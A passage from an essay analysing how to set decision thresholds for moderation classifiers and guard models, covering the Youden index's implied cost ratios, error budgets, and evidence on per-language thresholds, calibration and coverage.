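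A stronger reply is that the comparison with grading often fails in moderation. A classifier may give the same joke a higher score in Hindi than in Polish, which gives the Hindi speaker a reason to wish they had written in Polish. Long would probably call this miscalibration, which he does consider unfair, and correct the scores instead of equalising the rates. Correcting the scores works if they have only shifted, but not if the classifier ranks messages poorly in one language. With 10% prevalence and a threshold of 9.1% on a calibrated probability, the system flags 17% of benign messages in context A and 35% in context C. Innocent users in C seem to have a legitimate complaint, although Long could say their complaint is about the classifier's accuracy.

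Long also accepts that false-positive rates can matter indirectly. When a large share of a community's innocent members are punished, each further mistake may do more damage, which could justify a higher threshold for that community. This is probably the best fairness argument for an error budget in moderation, since people may give up on a platform that keeps removing harmless posts in their language. However, it is a stronger argument for capping false-positive rates than for equalizing them.

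An operator could, for example, flag everything above a 9.1% probability unless that would push a context's false-positive rate above 5%. In context A at 10% prevalence, the 5% ceiling would lower the false-positive rate from 17% to 5% and sensitivity from 85% to 64%. In context B at 2% prevalence, the false-positive rate is already 4%, so the ceiling would change nothing.

### Equal budgets, unequal protection

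Holding the false-positive rate constant lets sensitivity vary between contexts, as Rodríguez-Álvarez and Inácio point out. Contexts A and C have the same distribution of benign scores, so a 1% budget gives them the same threshold, but the system catches 37% of harmful messages in A, four times the share it catches in C. To catch 37% in C as well, the operator would have to flag 9% of benign messages there.

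Real guards can show even larger gaps. With a 1% budget on each test set, the reasoning guard that Chegini and colleagues trained caught 27% of harmful prompts in ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages to a chatbot. It caught 2% of harmful replies in SafeRLHF and none in XSTest, where it had caught 97% at the default threshold. These test sets differ in content, not language, but the guard would presumably have the same problem in a language where it ranks messages poorly.

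An operator who monitors only false positives wouldn't notice that sensitivity is 37% in A and 9% in C, because the false positive rate would be 1% in every context. Testing the classifier on 50 harmful examples from each would be enough to reveal the difference, since the standard error of the measured sensitivity would be about 7 percentage points in A and 4 in C.

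## What the Youden index assumes about costs and base rates

The Youden index doesn't seem to require any judgement about how bad errors are, unlike an error budget or a threshold on a calibrated probability, and some statisticians recommend it for that reason. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, quotes Fluss and colleagues as calling it the easiest index to apply because it requires no information about prevalence or the costs of errors.

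Smits shows that the index has a built-in cost ratio that depends on prevalence. People who disagree about separate Youden cut-points mostly disagree about whether that ratio is acceptable.

### The implied cost ratio

Let π be the prevalence, C_FN the cost of a miss and C_FP the cost of a false alarm. At threshold *c*, the average cost per message is

C_FN π [1 − Se(*c*)] + C_FP (1 − π) [1 − Sp(*c*)].

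Maximising Se(*c*) + Sp(*c*) is the same as minimising the sum of the two square brackets, with equal weight on each. In general, the threshold that does this also minimises the average cost only if C_FN π = C_FP (1 − π), which means

C_FN / C_FP = (1 − π) / π.

The ratio is 1 if half of all messages are harmful, 9 if 10% are, 99 if 1% are and 999 if 0.1% are. An operator who uses the Youden cut-point where 1% of messages are harmful is therefore acting as if one miss were as bad as 99 false alarms.

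The Youden index adds percentages rather than counting mistakes, so a mistake in the smaller class changes it more. Among 1,000 harmful and 99,000 benign messages, one miss lowers sensitivity by 0.1 percentage points, but one false alarm lowers specificity by only about 0.001 points.

Smits derives the same result with the two costs scaled to add up to one. The cost of missing a diseased person is then 1 − π, where π is the prevalence, and the cost of a false alarm is π, so their ratio is (1 − π)/π. Missing one diseased person therefore counts as much as three false alarms at a prevalence of 25%, but only a third as much as one false alarm at 75%.

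Youden wrote in 1950 that the index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives". Smits points out that this is true only when the prevalence is 50%, which is correct if the statement refers to individual mistakes. The index gives the two error rates equal weight at any prevalence, but a platform's users experience individual mistakes.

Smits also finds it hard to imagine an oncologist who worries more about missing lung cancer in a woman than in a man because fewer women have it. A moderation team that set a separate Youden cut-point for each language would be doing something similar. It would treat a missed threat as 11 times worse in a language where 1% of messages are harmful than in one where 10% are.

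The implied ratio can also be too low. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. A common threshold is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that a patient needs. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds between 5% and 40%. In the hospitals that tested the model, 49% of the tumours were malignant, so the Youden cut-point would correspond to a probability of 49%, higher than any threshold the clinicians gave. Van Calster and colleagues call the search for a Youden cut-point inconsistent with decision theory.

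An operator can end up with this cost ratio without knowing about the index. Moderation test sets are often half harmful and half benign. On such a set, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the most accurate threshold is the Youden cut-point. If the operator then uses that threshold on traffic with 1% harmful messages, the implied cost ratio rises from 1 to 99.

### The two contexts at 1% prevalence

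To see how much this matters, suppose the classifier is equally good in contexts A and B, but its scores are one unit higher in B. Each context has 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. The table gives total errors in both contexts and their total cost, counting each false alarm as 1.

| Thresholds in A and B | False alarms | Misses | Cost if a miss is worth 10 | Cost if a miss is worth 99 |
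|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Youden cut-points, 1 and 2 | 31,400 | 317 | 34,600 | 62,800 |
| Shared Youden threshold, 1.5 | 37,200 | 375 | 40,900 | 74,300 |
| None (flag nothing) | 0 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 198,000 |
| Best shared threshold for a ratio of 10, 2.94 | 2,800 | 1,303 | 15,800 | 131,700 |
| Best separate thresholds for a ratio of 10, 2.15 and 3.15 | 3,200 | 1,116 | 14,300 | 113,700 |

If a miss is as costly as 99 false alarms, separate Youden cut-points minimize the cost. It is 15% lower than with the best shared threshold, which is 1.5.

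If a miss counts as much as ten false alarms, separate Youden cut-points for each context are still better than a shared Youden threshold, but both are worse than switching the classifier off. Only about 5% of the messages they flag are harmful. A single raw threshold of 2.94, which takes costs into account but ignores the difference between the contexts, has less than half the misclassification cost of separate Youden cut-points.

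In this example, adjusting the threshold to the costs matters much more than separating the contexts. Starting from the shared Youden threshold, separating the contexts saves about 6,300 units, while adjusting the shared threshold to the costs saves 25,100. Separating the contexts after that saves only another 1,500.

Separate Youden cut-points beat flagging nothing once a miss is about 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and they beat the best shared threshold once it is about 40 times as bad. Ratios that high are plausible when a flag only sends the message to a reviewer and the harm is a credible threat of violence, but much less plausible when a flag deletes the message and the harm is an insult.

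The last two rows also show the danger of setting the ratio too low. If the operator assumes that a miss is worth ten false alarms when it is really worth 99, the separate cost-based thresholds have nearly twice the cost of the Youden cut-points.

The index does not reflect any of this, because J is 0.683 in each context whatever the prevalence. *Novel decision-theoretic and risk-stratification metrics of predictive performance* (2017) recommends multiplying J by 2π(1 − π), where π is the prevalence, to measure how well a test separates people by risk. For a J of 0.683, this gives 0.34 at a prevalence of 50% but only 0.014 at 1%, so a test with a high Youden index may still be of little use for a rare disease.

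### How far the best threshold moves

de Paula, Mouriño and Domingues (2026), in *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection*, derive a formula for the distance between the Youden cut-point and the threshold with the lowest expected cost:

distance ≈ ln[C_FP (1 − π) / (C_FN π)] / *g*,

where *g* measures how quickly the evidence of harm grows with the score. Precisely, it is the slope of ln(f₁/f₀) at the Youden cut-point, f₁ and f₀ being the densities of harmful and benign scores. The formula is an approximation for small distances, but it is exact when both classes are normal with the same variance.

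In context A, *g* is 2. If 1% of messages are harmful and a miss counts as much as ten false alarms, the best threshold is ln(9.9)/2, or 1.15, above the Youden cut-point, at 2.15 instead of 1. In context C, the class means are one unit apart, so *g* is 1 and the distance doubles to 2.29. The Youden cut-point is therefore furthest from the best threshold in the context where the classifier is weakest.

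Among 100,000 messages in C, the Youden cut-point of 0.5 produces about 30,500 false alarms and 309 misses, for a total cost of 33,600. The total cost would be 10,000 if nothing were flagged and 9,900 at the best threshold, 2.79, so at this cost ratio the classifier is almost worthless in C. An operator who looked only at the Youden index, which is 0.383, might reasonably conclude that the classifier was mediocre but useful.

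de Paula and colleagues also tested the difference on real data, using antibody levels to tell people who had been infected with the virus that causes COVID-19 from people who hadn't. For one antibody, the Youden cut-off was 191 units. They then assumed a prevalence of 10%, at which the index implies that a miss is worth nine false positives, and tried other ratios.

| Value of a miss, in false positives | Best cut-off | Reduction in expected cost compared with the Youden cut-off |
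|---|---|---|
| 3 | 306 | 13% |
| 1 | 526 | 39% |
| 1/3 | 1,002 | 63% |

The further the true ratio is from nine, the more the Youden cut-off adds to misclassification costs. De Paula and colleagues calculated these savings from distributions fitted to the same data, so the savings are probably somewhat overestimated.

### Is equal weight a fair default?

Defenders of the index can reply that operators rarely know how much harm each kind of error does. Weighting sensitivity and specificity equally then looks like a fair default, since it favours neither the people hurt by harmful messages nor the people whose innocent messages the system flags.

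Engineers at Meta have made a more specific argument for the index. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, consider AI judges, which are models that label whether a chatbot's replies break a policy. A team uses a judge to find out which of two chatbots breaks the policy more often. If a share *x* of a chatbot's replies are violations, the judge will flag a share

*y* = Se × *x* + (1 − Sp)(1 − *x*).

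If the true violation rates of two chatbots differ by Δ*x*, the measured rates differ by (Se + Sp − 1)Δ*x*. The factor Se + Sp − 1 is the Youden index, J, so a judge with a higher index preserves more of the true difference. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1)/2, and setting its threshold where J is highest.

They tested the first recommendation on 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, for chatbots with violation rates between 1% and 50%. In 75% of these choices, selecting by balanced accuracy identified the judge that ranked the chatbots best, compared with 68% for ordinary accuracy and 62% for the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity.

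This is a good argument for using the index to compare chatbots, but moderation is a different task. In one example from Collot and colleagues, two judges labelled 1,000 replies, of which 83 were violations. The first caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while the second caught 47 and raised 69. Collot and colleagues consider the first judge better because its Youden index is 0.61 and the second's is 0.49. But a team that deletes whatever its judge flags would catch 16 more violations with the first judge and wrongly delete 64 more replies, which is worthwhile only if a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that a judge with higher balanced accuracy may have more false positives or other properties that matter in a particular application.

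Even for comparing chatbots, the Youden cut-point isn't always the best threshold when violations are rare. Suppose a judge's scores are distributed as in context A and about 1% of replies are violations. The Youden cut-point preserves 68% of a true difference between two chatbots, while a threshold of 2.15 preserves only 43%. But the higher threshold flags 2% of replies instead of 17%, so the measured rates vary less from sample to sample. For a small true difference, the measured difference relative to sampling noise is about 1.65 times as large at 2.15 as at the Youden cut-point.

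Not knowing the cost ratio is different from believing that it is 99 in one language and 9 in another, so the more general defence, that equal weight is fair when costs are unknown, seems weak as a rule for moderation. An operator who chooses accuracy, the most common alternative, also chooses a cost ratio. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad, and reports that it was the most common metric at two of the three machine-learning conferences surveyed. At 1% prevalence, the most accurate threshold in context A is 3.30, which catches only 10% of harmful messages.

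Operators who can't name an exact ratio can often name a range, as the ovarian surgeons did. Flores and colleagues propose comparing classifiers by averaging the cost of errors over only the plausible range. A range also narrows the choice of threshold. If a miss is between 5 and 50 times as bad as a false alarm and prevalence is 1%, the best threshold in context A is between 1.34 and 2.49, which rules out the Youden cut-point of 1.

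A threshold of 1.92, which suits a ratio of about 16, would cost at most 4,400 units more per 100,000 messages than the best threshold for the true ratio, while the Youden cut-point could cost 12,400 more. The Youden cut-point would still be the better of the two if the true ratio were 50, so an operator who suspects that misses are very costly has some reason to prefer it.

Smits, too, accepts the index in some settings. When a disease is rare, the index favours high sensitivity, which a health system may well want if a positive screening result only sends someone to a doctor. When a disease is common, the index favours high specificity, which the system may want if a positive result leads to an invasive procedure. Smits objects to using the index without checking whether its cost ratio fits the setting.

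### Weighting the index

A natural repair is to weight the two rates unequally. The weighted Youden cut-point is the threshold that maximises

*w* Se(*c*) + (1 − *w*) Sp(*c*),

where *w* is a number between 0 and 1, and 0.5 gives the ordinary cut-point. In an example from *ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence* (2021), raising the weight on misses from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the best cut-off from 65.7 to 56.7.

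Comparing this expression with the average cost shows which weight an operator needs:

*w* / (1 − *w*) = C_FN π / [C_FP (1 − π)].

If a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, *w* should be 0.53 where 10% of messages are harmful, but only 0.09 where 1% are. With these weights, the weighted Youden cut-point is the threshold with the lowest expected cost.

Choosing *w* by intuition is risky because the trade-off it implies depends on prevalence. An operator who thinks misses matter more might set *w* to 0.7 everywhere. That treats a miss as being as bad as 21 false alarms at 10% prevalence, and 231 at 1%. If the operator thinks a miss is only as bad as ten false alarms, sensitivity should get much less than half the weight at 1% prevalence, even though a miss is the worse mistake.

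This correction removes the index's main attraction, because the operator now needs both the cost ratio and the prevalence. The costs may be hard to agree on. *Evaluating cutpoints for the MHI-5 and MCS using the GHQ-12*, a study of mental-health questionnaires, describes the weighted sum but notes that the consequences of the two errors were difficult to compare. Silveira and colleagues promote the ordinary index, but they also say that which error matters more is a clinical decision, not a statistical one, and that is a good argument for making the weight explicit.

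Weighting doesn't make the cut-off easier to estimate either. Wang, Fang and Li (2025), in *Optimal Linear Combination of Biomarkers by Weighted Youden Index Maximization*, prove that the error in their estimated cut-off shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, the same rate as for a direct search with the ordinary index.

### When prevalence differs between contexts

A message that scores exactly at the Youden cut-point has a probability of harm equal to the prevalence. If each context has its own cut-point, the system therefore flags a message when its probability of harm is above the prevalence in that context. For example, it flags a message that is 5% likely to be harmful if 1% of messages in that language are harmful, but not if 10% are. The system therefore requires a higher probability of harm before it acts in languages where users see more abuse.

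This can't always be justified as a way to get the highest possible Youden index, because separate cut-points don't always maximize the index over all traffic when prevalence differs, as in the earlier example where most of the harmful messages were in B.

A short proof shows which rule does. Suppose there are *N* messages in total and a share π of them are harmful, counting all contexts together. Take a message whose probability of harm, given its score and context, is *r*. Flagging it raises the expected number of harmful messages caught by *r* and the expected number of false alarms by 1 − *r*. Because there are *N*π harmful messages and *N*(1 − π) benign ones, flagging it changes the pooled index by

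*r* / (*N*π) − (1 − *r*) / [*N*(1 − π)] = (*r* − π) / [*N*π(1 − π)].

This is positive when *r* is above π and negative when *r* is below π. The rule with the highest pooled index therefore uses the same threshold in every context, flagging each message whose calibrated probability of harm is above the overall prevalence.

Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, reach an equivalent result for the balanced error rate, which is the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate, or (1 − J)/2. They prove that its lowest possible value is the average over all cases of

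½ min{*r*/π, (1 − *r*)/(1 − π)}.

The first term is the penalty for passing a case, and the second is the penalty for flagging it. The penalty for flagging is smaller exactly when *r* is above π.

To see the size of the effect, suppose 10% of the 100,000 messages in context A are harmful, but only 1% of the 100,000 in context B. Overall prevalence is then 5.5%. In the last column, a miss again counts as ten false alarms.

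| Rule | Thresholds in A and B | Sensitivity in A and B | False-positive rate in A and B | Pooled index | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Youden cut-points | 1 and 2 | 84% and 84% | 16% and 16% | 0.683 | 47,400 |
| Flag above 5.5% probability | 0.68 and 2.88 | 91% and 55% | 25% and 3% | 0.740 | 39,200 |
| Flag above 9.1% probability | 0.95 and 3.15 | 85% and 44% | 17% and 2% | 0.726 | 37,200 |

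Compared with separate Youden cut-points, the 5.5% rule reduces misses from about 1,750 to 1,380 and false alarms from 30,000 to 25,400. Yet the index falls within each context, from 0.683 in both to 0.658 in A and 0.519 in B. The pooled index rises because the rule accepts more false alarms in A, where doing so catches many more harmful items, and fewer in B, where accepting them would catch few.

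Almost all of the extra cost of separate Youden cut-points comes from B, where the Youden cut-point adds 10,100 units to the cost of the best threshold. In A it adds only about 60, because at 10% prevalence the index weights a miss as heavily as nine false alarms, close to the assumed ten. An operator could therefore use Youden cut-points in contexts where the implied ratio is about right, but would have to know the prevalence and the cost ratio to identify them.

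People in B may still prefer the Youden cut-point, which catches 84% of the harmful messages there instead of 55% or 44%. The pooled index gives no weight to how evenly protection is spread.

Xu and colleagues assume for convenience that prevalence is equal across contexts, and this result shows what goes wrong when it isn't. Their direct method uses the overall prevalence to weight errors in every context, so it maximises the pooled index. With enough messages from A and B, its thresholds would be close to 0.68 and 2.88, not the Youden cut-points of 1 and 2. An operator who cares about total errors might prefer 0.68 and 2.88, but the method is meant to find the Youden cut-points.

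### Cut-offs chosen by purpose

*Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* (Zerenner, Manohar and colleagues, 2026) compares the Youden cut-off with cut-offs for particular uses. The study covers repeated visits by 1,094 people with Parkinson's disease, who took a short cognitive test at each visit. The maximum score was 30, and lower scores suggest impairment. Clinicians diagnosed dementia at 2.3% of visits.

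Zerenner and colleagues chose one cut-off with the Youden index and another for screening, where they required a sensitivity of at least 80%. For research on how common dementia is, they chose a cut-off that classifies about the right number of people as having it.

| Cut-off for dementia | Score | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 25 or below | 91.3% | 71.5% | 7.0% |
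| Youden | 23 or below | 77.9% | 85.8% | 11.4% |
| Matched to prevalence | 17 or below | 32.7% | 98.6% | 35.4% |

They also looked for a diagnostic cut-off with specificity and precision of at least 80%, but no score met both conditions. They conclude that no single cut-off is best for every purpose, and that the equal weighting in the Youden index is "rarely aligned with real-world clinical or research needs".

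At a prevalence of 2.3%, the Youden index counts a missed case of dementia as equal to about 42 false alarms. Raising the cut-off from 17 to 23 catches about 47 more of the 104 visits with dementia but adds about 570 false alarms, or 12 for each extra case. That could be worthwhile if a positive result leads to a fuller assessment, but it would be very bad for a researcher counting cases, because at 23 the test identifies dementia at nearly seven times as many visits as the clinicians did.

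The exact scores may not apply elsewhere. The participants were unusually well educated, and the clinicians could see the test results when they made their diagnoses, which probably made the test look more accurate than it is. The best cut-off still depends on what people do with the result.

A moderation platform might similarly use one classifier's scores in a single language to delete posts, to choose posts for human review and to estimate how much abuse users see. The score distributions are the same for all three uses, so the Youden cut-point is also the same, even though a false alarm does far more harm when it deletes a post than when it takes a few seconds of a reviewer's time.

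## One threshold or many across languages and groups

The case for separate thresholds depends on how much a classifier's scores differ between languages and groups. No published study appears to have fitted separate Youden cut-points by language or group for a toxicity classifier or guard model. Two large studies from late 2026 tested whether thresholds carry over between languages, but mostly on tasks other than moderation, and with a target other than the Youden index.

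### The nearest matches

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) collected people's ratings of internet comments and found the threshold on Perspective's scores that gave the highest F1 for each person. These personal thresholds were more accurate than the best shared one for 71.5% of participants. Thresholds for demographic groups helped less, raising accuracy by 0% to 20.6%, and splitting people by age helped most. The gains come from disagreement among readers, since Perspective gives a comment the same score whoever reads it. They don't show whether Perspective scores messages written by one group too high.

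*Hate, Obscenity, and Insults* (2021), a study of the YouTube comments that children see, chose the threshold with the best trade-off between sensitivity and specificity for each category of harm, a criterion very like the Youden index. The threshold was 0.52 for toxic comments, 0.27 for obscene ones and 0.21 for insults, so a uniform threshold of 0.5 would probably have missed many insults. The study did not vary the thresholds by language or audience.

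*Steer-to-Detect* (2026), a detector of AI-written text, uses the Youden index to set one threshold for all text. For some models' writing, that threshold was stricter than necessary and caught less than a threshold set by a false-positive limit. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) gives toxicity classifiers a separate threshold for each collection of comments, chosen so that the classifier flags the same share of comments as the reference labels do. This makes the numbers of misses and false alarms equal, whereas the Youden cut-point minimises the sum of the miss rate and the false-positive rate.

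### An English threshold in thirteen other languages

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du and colleagues) tested 25 decision models in 14 languages. A decision model is a language model trained to give a probability for each possible answer to a question, such as which tool to use or whether a request is harmful. The probability of the top answer is the model's confidence. If it reaches a threshold, the application accepts the answer. Otherwise, the application passes the question to a person or another system. The models answered the same questions in each language, so differences in difficulty between tests can't explain the results.

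For each model, the researchers found the lowest threshold at which 95% of accepted English answers were correct. On average, the models accepted 85% of English answers at these thresholds. The researchers then applied each model's English threshold to the other languages, and also fitted new thresholds on labelled items from each language.

| Language | Accuracy at the English threshold | Own threshold, 50 labels | Own threshold, 500 labels | Share accepted when accuracy is 95% |
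|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malay | 93.8% | 93.8% | 94.9% | 79% |
| Russian | 93.4% | 93.8% | 94.9% | 81% |
| Hindi | 91.3% | 93.7% | 94.9% | 71% |
| Swahili | 90.6% | 93.5% | 94.8% | 62% |
| Tamil | 90.0% | 93.4% | 94.8% | 60% |
| Average of all 13 | 92.6% | 93.7% | 94.9% | 73% |

The English threshold fails because confidence falls less than accuracy. Outside English, accuracy dropped by 3.5 percentage points on average and confidence by only 1.8. Too many wrong answers therefore stayed above the threshold, and in Tamil the error rate among accepted answers rose from 5% to 10%.

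A few labels help mainly in languages where the English threshold is badly wrong. In Tamil, a threshold fitted on 50 labels removed about a third of the errors, while in Malay it was no better than the English one. With 200 labels per language, average accuracy was 94.7%. The small samples fall short of 95% because the method picks the lowest threshold that looks accurate enough, and with few labels some thresholds look accurate by chance.

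New thresholds can mean more human review, though. At the English threshold, the models accept about 800 of every 1,000 Tamil answers and get 80 of them wrong. At a Tamil threshold that restores 95% accuracy, they accept 600 and get 30 wrong. The stricter threshold avoids 50 errors but sends 200 more questions to people, which is worthwhile if avoiding one error justifies more than four extra reviews.

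Tamil loses so much coverage partly because the models' confidence scores are also worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones in Tamil, and changing the threshold can't fix that. The chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 89.5% in English to 85.3% for the same items in Tamil.

The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. All eight models built on Qwen3.8, a Chinese open-weight model, lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. One developer made both a Qwen-based model, which lost 15.0 points, and a model based on Google's Gemma 4, which lost 3.0. An operator with many Tamil users would probably gain more from changing the model than from changing the threshold.

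### Results on safety questions

Four of the tests that Du and colleagues ran in parallel concern content safety. The table gives averages over the 25 models and the languages in each test.

| Test | Question | Accuracy in English | Change in accuracy outside English | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuardPrompts | Is the request harmful? | 90.8% | −4.7 points | −1.5 points |
| MultiJail | Is the request harmful? | 84.0% | −3.5 points | −1.5 points |
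| SEA-SafeguardBench | Is the request harmful? | 89.6% | −1.1 points | −1.0 points |
| RTP-LX | Is the text toxic? | 56.6% | −6.1 points | −1.3 points |

Swahili was the worst case, with accuracy on safety questions falling by 15 points while confidence fell by only about 3. On human-translated toxicity items, accuracy dropped by 37 points in Swahili and 20 in Thai. The sizes of these drops are uncertain, because each test had at most 100 items per language, and the models were already weak on the toxicity test in English. Du and colleagues fitted their thresholds to all tasks together, but an English threshold would presumably do worse on Swahili safety questions than its overall 90.6%.

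In Tamil, accuracy on safety questions fell by only 5 points, which is surprising given how badly the models did in Tamil overall. The drop was probably small because a language model had translated the Tamil toxicity items. Du and colleagues checked this by giving all 25 models the same reading-comprehension and logical-inference items in two translations, one by people and one by a language model. In all 23 combinations of test and language, the models did better on the language model's translation, though the difference was statistically significant in only 12. On the inference test, accuracy was 91.2% in English, 87.1% on the language model's translations and 81.2% on the human ones.

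Machine translations probably stay closer to the English original, which makes them easier to classify. A team that checks its English threshold by having a language model translate its labelled English posts into Tamil could therefore conclude that the threshold works, and then find that it fails on posts written by Tamil speakers.

English isn't always the safest language, however. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how often chatbots comply with harmful requests in ten languages. Of 61 combinations of model and settings, 22 failed most often in English. The Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of harmful requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali, and failure to understand the requests explained very little of the difference. These results concern chatbots' own refusals, not classifiers, but they are a reason to measure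 performance in a language before changing its threshold, instead of assuming that every language other than English needs stricter treatment.

### Correcting the probabilities instead

An operator who prefers a single threshold would recalibrate each language's probabilities. Du and colleagues tried this with temperature scaling. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

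| Models and languages | No correction | Temperature from English | Temperature from 50 labels in the language | Temperature from 500 labels in the language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models, 13 languages | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| All models, Swahili | 4.3 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| All models, Tamil | 5.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Two Qwen3.5 models, 13 languages | 4.8 | 13.6 | 9.7 | 8.9 |

With 500 labels, recalibration closed a little under a third of the gap on average, and nearly half of it in Tamil. With 50 labels, it didn't narrow the gap on average, and it slightly widened the gap in Swahili. Reusing the English temperature helped a little but overcorrected, leaving the models about 2 points less confident than they should have been.

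For the two models built on Qwen3.5, temperature scaling made calibration much worse however many labels the researchers used. The correction a single temperature applies evidently doesn't fit these models. A more flexible method such as isotonic regression might do better, but it would need more labels. Whichever method they use, operators should check the corrected probabilities against held-out labels before relying on them.

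### Who gets an automatic answer

Even if accepted answers are equally accurate in two languages, speakers of one language may get far fewer of them. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, measured this on commercial services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. They sent each service 1,000 voice-assistant requests in 51 languages and asked which of 59 things the user wanted. Coverage is the share of requests handled automatically, meaning those whose top answer had a probability of at least 0.9. The rest would go to a person.

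In one example, OpenAI's model correctly recognised a question about the time in English, Swahili and Javanese. It gave probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, so only the English speaker would have got an automatic answer.

| Service | English, threshold of 0.9 | Swahili, threshold of 0.9 | Javanese, threshold of 0.9 | English, own threshold for 5% error | Average of the other 50 languages, own thresholds |
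|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 59% | 36% | 27% | 57.8% | 40.5% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 41% | 47% | 81.1% | 63.1% |
| Perplexity | 78% | 48% | 55% | 86.7% | 67.8% |

At a threshold of 0.9, few automatic answers were wrong, with error rates of at most 8.2% in any language. The larger problem was that many correct answers went to a person unnecessarily. With OpenAI's model, this happened to 32% of all Swahili requests and 22% of English ones.

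For OpenAI's model, this did not show up in the usual measure of calibration, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. That gap was within 1.8 points of the English figure in every language, but coverage was up to 32 points lower than in English. A model that is less accurate in a language can still be well calibrated there if its confidence is also lower, but it will then rarely be confident enough to keep coverage high.

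Yao and colleagues then gave each language its own threshold, set so that about 5% of automatic answers would be wrong. Coverage in English was still 17 to 19 points higher than the average for the other languages on all three services. Coverage remains unequal at equal error rates because the services separate right answers from wrong ones less well in some languages. Setting the same limit on false positives for every group leaves sensitivity unequal for much the same reason.

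People had written these requests in English and then translated them, which might have favoured English. To check, Yao and colleagues used requests that native speakers of 16 African languages had written, along with human translations into English. English still had an advantage. Among requests that a service understood in both versions, it handled the English version 25 to 33 percentage points more often.

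### How many labels a trustworthy threshold needs

An average can be close to the target while many individual thresholds miss it. When Yao and colleagues fitted thresholds on half of their items and tested them on the other half, the average error was 5.1% to 5.2%, but about half of the thresholds had errors above 5%, as one would expect when choosing the lowest threshold that meets the target in a sample. The results from Du and colleagues suggest that 200 labels per language are nearly enough, since average accuracy was then within half a point of the target, but many of the individual thresholds may still have missed it.

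An operator who needs more assurance can certify a threshold. In Yao and colleagues' version, the operator starts with a strict threshold of 0.99 and tests whether the labelled answers above it rule out an error rate over 5% with 90% confidence. If they do, the operator tests the next threshold down, and continues until one fails. The operator then certifies the last threshold that passed.

The first test alone requires at least 45 labelled answers above 0.99 with no mistakes among them. A system with a 5% error rate would have just under a 10% chance of getting all 45 right (0.95⁴⁵), but more than a 10% chance with 44. The table gives the share of attempts, across all languages, that produced a certified threshold.

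| Labels per language | Microsoft | Perplexity | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 0.2% | 4% | 0% |
| 150 | 30% | 27% | 2% |
| 300 | 63% | 55% | 11% |
| 500 | 87% | 78% | 18% |

OpenAI's model is hard to certify partly because it already has an error rate of about 5% in English at a threshold of 0.9. Coverage also remains unequal across languages. With 500 labels, certified thresholds let Perplexity's model handle 78% of English requests and an average of 46% in the other languages, counting failed attempts as zero.

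Moderation would usually need many more labels, because the limit would apply to errors on one class. Certifying that a threshold misses no more than 5% of harmful messages in a language would take at least 45 harmful messages in that language, and the classifier would have to flag all of them. If 1% of messages are harmful, a random sample would need about 4,500 messages to include that many. Targeted searches can find harmful messages faster, but they tend to find the obvious ones, which would make the threshold look better than it is.

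### Translating messages into English first

An operator can translate everything into English and apply the English threshold instead of adjusting thresholds. Yao and colleagues translated all 50,000 non-English requests with a small OpenAI model. At a threshold of 0.9, coverage in Swahili rose from 36% to 58% on OpenAI's service, from 41% to 72% on Microsoft's and from 48% to 76% on Perplexity's. These results were close to the English figures. For requests that a service understood in both languages, the average English advantage fell from 9–12 points to about 1 point.

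Some of the extra coverage came with extra errors. In Swahili, the error rate among automatic answers rose from 4.0% to 6.1% on Perplexity's service and from 5.8% to 7.1% on OpenAI's. When each language had its own threshold for 5% error, translation reduced the English lead from 18.0 to 6.7 points on Microsoft's service and from 18.9 to 10.8 on Perplexity's. On OpenAI's, the lead fell from 17.3 to 13.7, a change too small to distinguish from noise. Coverage was still poor in some languages after translation, and it was lowest in Khmer on all three services.

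This seems cheaper than collecting labels in 50 languages, but it may work less well for harmful content. A request to a voice assistant keeps its meaning in plain English, while an insult often depends on tone or a particular word. In Du and colleagues' tests, accuracy hardly changed between languages for identifying a text's topic but fell by 6 points for judging toxicity.

Machine translators also mishandle harmful text. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a guard model for 46 languages, used language models to translate harmful prompts for training. These models typically refused 5% to 20% of the prompts in each language, and without explicit instructions they turned slang into polite standard prose. An operator could send refused text to human review, but softened abuse would be harder to notice.

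### An accuracy target isn't a Youden cut-point

The studies by Du and colleagues and Yao and colleagues are the best available evidence on thresholds across languages, but neither tests the Youden rule. Both set a threshold on confidence in the top answer. For a yes-or-no question about harm, a threshold of 0.9 means flagging a message if the probability of harm is at least 90%, passing it if the probability is at most 10%, and sending the rest to a person. The Youden rule instead uses a single threshold on the harm score, with no middle band.

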